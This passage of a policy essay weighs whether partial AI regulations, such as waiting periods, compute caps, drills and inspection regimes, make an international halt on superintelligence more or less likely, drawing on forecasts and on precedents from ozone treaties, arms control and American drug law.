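| No measure | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Builds machinery, reassures some people | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
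| Builds machinery, reassures many people | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Builds almost nothing, reassures some people | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

A measure that raises readiness to 0.50 helps as long as demand stays above 0.10. The measure in the last row raises readiness only to 0.27, so it does harm if demand falls by more than about 7%, to below about 0.185.

If demand for a halt fell as far as support did in the carbon-tax experiment with the largest drop, readiness would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.43 to make up for it. An inspection system might raise it that much, but a duty to publish safety plans wouldn't.

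The calculation leaves out the benefit of delay itself. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a halt and 10% with one. If a halt has a 5% chance, the overall risk is 48%. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a halt to 4%, but gives researchers enough extra time to cut the risk without a halt to 45%. The overall risk falls to about 44%, even though a halt is less likely.

In this example, a halt was so unlikely that cutting the risk without one by half a percentage point would have been enough to justify the measure. If the measure had instead lowered the chance of a halt from 50% to 40%, the risk without one would have had to fall by almost seven points to justify it. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could do a lot of good. But for people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone whether it arrives in 2028 or 2030, a two-year delay helps only if it leads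 to a halt, so they have good reason to care only about the last column of the table.

The model also treats demand for a halt as one number, although the American and Chinese governments would both have to want one. A strict American law could reassure American voters while convincing Chinese officials that the United States is serious. And the model counts a halt that comes too late as a success.

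### Six features that favour a halt

A partial measure is more likely to lead to a halt if it has these features:

1. Its limits tighten automatically unless somebody acts to stop them.
2. Officials have the power to stop development and have practised using it.
3. The law includes a plain statement that it is not enough to prevent superintelligence.
4. Rival countries can inspect compliance and join on the same terms.
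5. Stronger laws elsewhere stay in force.
6. If the measure expires, a stricter rule takes its place.

Automatic tightening is necessary because better algorithms weaken a fixed limit. At the rate of improvement that Carlsmith cites, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half. If each reduction needs a new vote, companies also get a new chance to block it.

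A law can make a limit harder to loosen than to tighten and still let regulators loosen it if they have good reason, such as better safety methods. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Publication would discourage them from disguising ordinary development as safety work, since competitors would get the results free. Regulators would adjust the percentages based on how fast they found AI was improving. The law could turn this into a ratchet by raising the percentages automatically whenever progress exceeded a set speed.

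The Institute for Progress proposes a similar trigger. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have reasons to move computing power and staff to other work, such as building applications for existing models. If the threshold is set early, officials don't have to define "too dangerous" while a company waits for permission to release its best model.

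An agency with the legal power to stop AI development may be unable to use it, for example because judges object or inspectors don't know which machines to check. A drill would reveal some of these problems. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a stopgap, that companies use all their computing power to serve customers. An agency could order this without warning for three days a year. Companies would lose less than 1% of their training time, and inspectors would learn whether training had stopped.

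Anthropic has shown that a company can reschedule a large training run. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it moved the start of its next run from November to January and may wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. But small-scale research continued, and nobody outside the company ordered the delay.

The same carbon-tax research supports stating in the law itself that the law is insufficient, since being honest about the milder policy's limits restored support for the tax. A minister may still claim that the new law solves the problem, but opponents could then quote its text in reply. Legislators may be reluctant to vote for a bill that includes such a statement, though they might accept a narrower one, for instance that no national law can stop other countries from building superintelligence.

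Inspection can begin with what rivals can already see. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that countries agree on a minimum time between frontier releases, because release dates are public even when technical details are secret. If one side broke the agreement, everyone could speed up again. The proposal compares such an agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the Soviet Union could prefer a freeze that left it slightly behind to a race it might lose badly.

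SALT is a less encouraging precedent than that suggests. The 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, partly to offset American advantages in warheads and bombers. China might similarly ask for compensation before accepting second place. A release calendar could also start cooperation but couldn't verify a halt, because it can't show what companies do with models they don't release.

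Stronger laws elsewhere let supporters of a halt keep making progress in one legislature when another blocks them. A federal override of state law can also shut down inspections that a state has already begun. Companies reply that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. Congress could avoid most of that expense and confusion by letting one audit satisfy every government with the same requirement, while leaving states free to require more.

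American drug law shows why the default matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, it has had to wait for the agency's approval. An AI law could likewise set a strict default for when it expires. For example, it could cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, then lower the cap to 10²⁵ if Congress hadn't renewed or replaced it. Companies would then need Congress to act before they could do larger training runs, whereas with an ordinary expiry date they could escape the cap by delaying a new law.

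Congress might cancel the stricter rule each time it was about to take effect, as it repeatedly raises the limit on government debt. Making restrictions hard to end is also risky. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates for the institutions that restrain AI, so that they can't entrench their power. The two ideas can work together if the default is a simple ban that ordinary courts can enforce, and any special surveillance powers lapse unless the legislature renews them.

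### How the proposals of 2026 compare

None of these proposals has all six features. "Later talks" means the proposer wants an international agreement but doesn't build foreign inspection into the domestic rules.

| Feature | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's limits | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | October draft bill | Westover's interim rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tightening | No, but an agency can lengthen the wait | No; limits can rise | No, but an official adjusts the threshold yearly | None known | Only in the rule with a fixed date |
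| Tested power to stop | Power, untested | None | Power, untested | Only through a judge | Power, untested |
| Statement that it isn't enough | Partly | No | Partly | None known | Yes |
| Inspection open to rivals | Later talks | None | Later talks | None known | Later talks |
| Stronger laws survive | Mostly | Not addressed | Unclear | No | Not addressed |
| Stricter rule on expiry | None | None | No; the pause gives way to chartered development | None known | None |

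With a fixed cutoff date, Westover's rules become stricter over time without anyone changing them. If companies may not use any model made after January 2026 for AI research, the best model they can use stays the same while the frontier advances. If the rule instead bars models made in the last six months, the best model they can use improves over time.

The Sanders–Casar bill has the strongest power to stop, but its pause ends once a new department is ready to review models, which is the wrong default for a halt. Its sponsors could fix this by making the pause last until Congress votes to end it. Amodei's waiting period would need a smaller change. The law could start it at 60 days and double it for each new generation of models, unless the agency found that a shorter wait was safe. Without such a finding, the wait would reach 480 days by the fourth generation.

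Mowshowitz doubts that testing and auditing will constrain the main companies, since they already test their models. A test can help bring about a halt only if someone can act on a bad result. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the government to be able to block models. He expects officials to make disputed judgements, but argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

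Giving officials the power to stop development and letting rivals inspect each other probably matter most, because a halt can't work without them. Including the statement and letting stronger laws stand mainly protect demand for a halt. Both are easy to add, but they can't make up for a measure's failure to build any of the capacity a halt needs.

### Whether a series of steps can finish in time

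Even a well-designed measure needs time to lead to another. Governments took almost three years to go from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to end them, and 33 years to go from a partial ban on nuclear tests to a full one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months after Amodei's second essay. If it succeeds, then even if governments had agreed on a first AI measure when that essay appeared and moved as fast as they did on CFCs, their next agreement would come about 18 months after automated research began.

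A company has reasons to sound ambitious, so its target may not match what it expects to happen. But Amodei also expects AI to move faster than lawmakers. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with policy, which "moves very slowly". In September, he wanted companies to agree on standards while they waited for a law, The Indian Express reports.

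There are also good reasons to expect slower progress. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that bigger projects take longer to build. When the largest AI supercomputer used about 300 megawatts, the next tenfold increase in size required sites of more than a gigawatt, which usually take years to build. Meta's Hyperion site was due to take four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has put human-level AI about a decade away. If he is right, governments would have enough time to complete a sequence of steps like the ozone treaty's three times, but not enough to complete one like the test ban's. But construction delays may not slow AI much if automated researchers find better algorithms for the chips that companies already have.

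Partial measures could also provide some of the time that later steps need. Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's waiting period on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. His median estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
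|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

On these estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would make up only a small part of the missing 18 months. Supporters of steps would need a much larger first step, such as Westover's limit on computing power for research, or they would need the slow forecasts to be right.

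The choice between steps and an immediate demand for a halt therefore depends partly on how likely slow progress is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign for an immediate halt has a 3% chance of success however fast AI develops. A campaign that begins with smaller steps has no chance if automated research arrives within three years and an 8% chance if it arrives later. The campaign for steps does better if slow progress is more than 37.5% likely. Someone who thinks fast progress is slightly more likely than not could still reasonably prefer to start with steps.

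### The case for asking at once

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He rejects the usual order, in which countries practise small restrictions before they negotiate large ones. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence whatever happened, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in one country couldn't be enough.

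Häggström uses an analogy to explain why gradual slowing might fail. A driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is, has to stop, because slowing to 50 km/h wouldn't make them safe. After Amodei gave figures for his proposal in November, Häggström decided that slowing to 85 km/h would have described it better than slowing to 50.

The analogy is persuasive if nobody can tell how close the danger is. But a driver can stop alone, whereas if one country stops, another may continue. Carlsmith also doubts that restraint should be one long stop. He prefers limits at each new level of capability, with a fair chance to meet the standard for the next. His approach needs tests that people can trust, which, as Westover argues, don't exist yet.

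A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to pause again. If nothing dangerous happened, they might conclude that the first pause was pointless. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, after the attacks of 2026.

The usual reply to demands for an immediate halt is that governments must first build the means to enforce one, which is why Barnett and Scher want an "off switch" first. This argument is weaker for domestic action. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though preparing would make this cheaper and more effective. Critics answer that no statute mentions limits on frontier training, so an agency would probably need a new law first. A legislature can write such a law quickly if it wants to, but verification between rivals is much harder to speed up.

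Carlsmith points to the Second World War as evidence of what governments can do when they are frightened enough. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The war is also evidence for preparing early. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States had already ordered many of the aircraft carriers it would use in the Pacific from 1943. It couldn't have built them in a few months once it was at war, however much money and determination it had.

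### Crises and what is ready when they come

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable. He called these moments policy windows, and they tend to close quickly. He also thought that success on one subject could open a window for a similar one, which is some support for starting with a modest AI law.

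The history of American drug law fits his account well. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one in 1938. That law let the FDA hold back new drugs, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this power to keep thalidomide off the American market. In July 1962, after the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, the *Washington Post* reported what she had done. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959 and had a bill waiting. Congress passed a version of it by October.

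So the first law prepared the way for the second. It put someone in a position to refuse the drug, and her refusal became the best argument for giving the agency more power. But it also took a disaster to pass each law, and the result was licensing, under which companies bring new drugs to market every year. The crisis also changed Kefauver's bill. He had wanted to lower drug prices, but Congress dropped his provisions on patents and kept the ones on safety and effectiveness. Legislators could similarly respond to an AI crisis by passing only the easiest parts of a bill for a halt.

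In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that the response to a disaster depends partly on who is ready to use the event to press for change. Scientists and engineers who wanted better protection against earthquakes were well organised, and debate after earthquakes turned to prevention. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and debate after them was more about relief.

Change can also build up without a single decisive event. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how criticism of nuclear power had spread through the press and Congress well before the accident at Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face barely changed poll results, but within three months it had helped prompt Amodei's call for pacing and a bill to ban superintelligence. It seems to have opened a window for action among politicians and company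 leaders more than it changed voters' minds.

A frightening incident could also make a halt less likely. If people blamed an AI attack on terrorists or China, they might demand better American AI to defend against it. An incident strengthens the case for a halt only if people see the development of more powerful AI as the danger, and campaigners would have to persuade them of that within days. Barnett and Scher list planning for an AI emergency among the subjects that need research, including how to learn the right lessons from one.

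Windows for legislation also differ in length, which limits what governments can build during them. Congress took about three months to change drug law after the thalidomide story, and 17 months to pass an oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, although it had debated such laws since the 1970s. In either period, governments could pass an already drafted national ban, and they might complete the chip register in MIRI's draft treaty. They couldn't develop tamper-resistant chips or give American and Chinese inspectors much practice at working together. A campaign with little time before the next crisis would do best to use it on the chips and the joint inspections.
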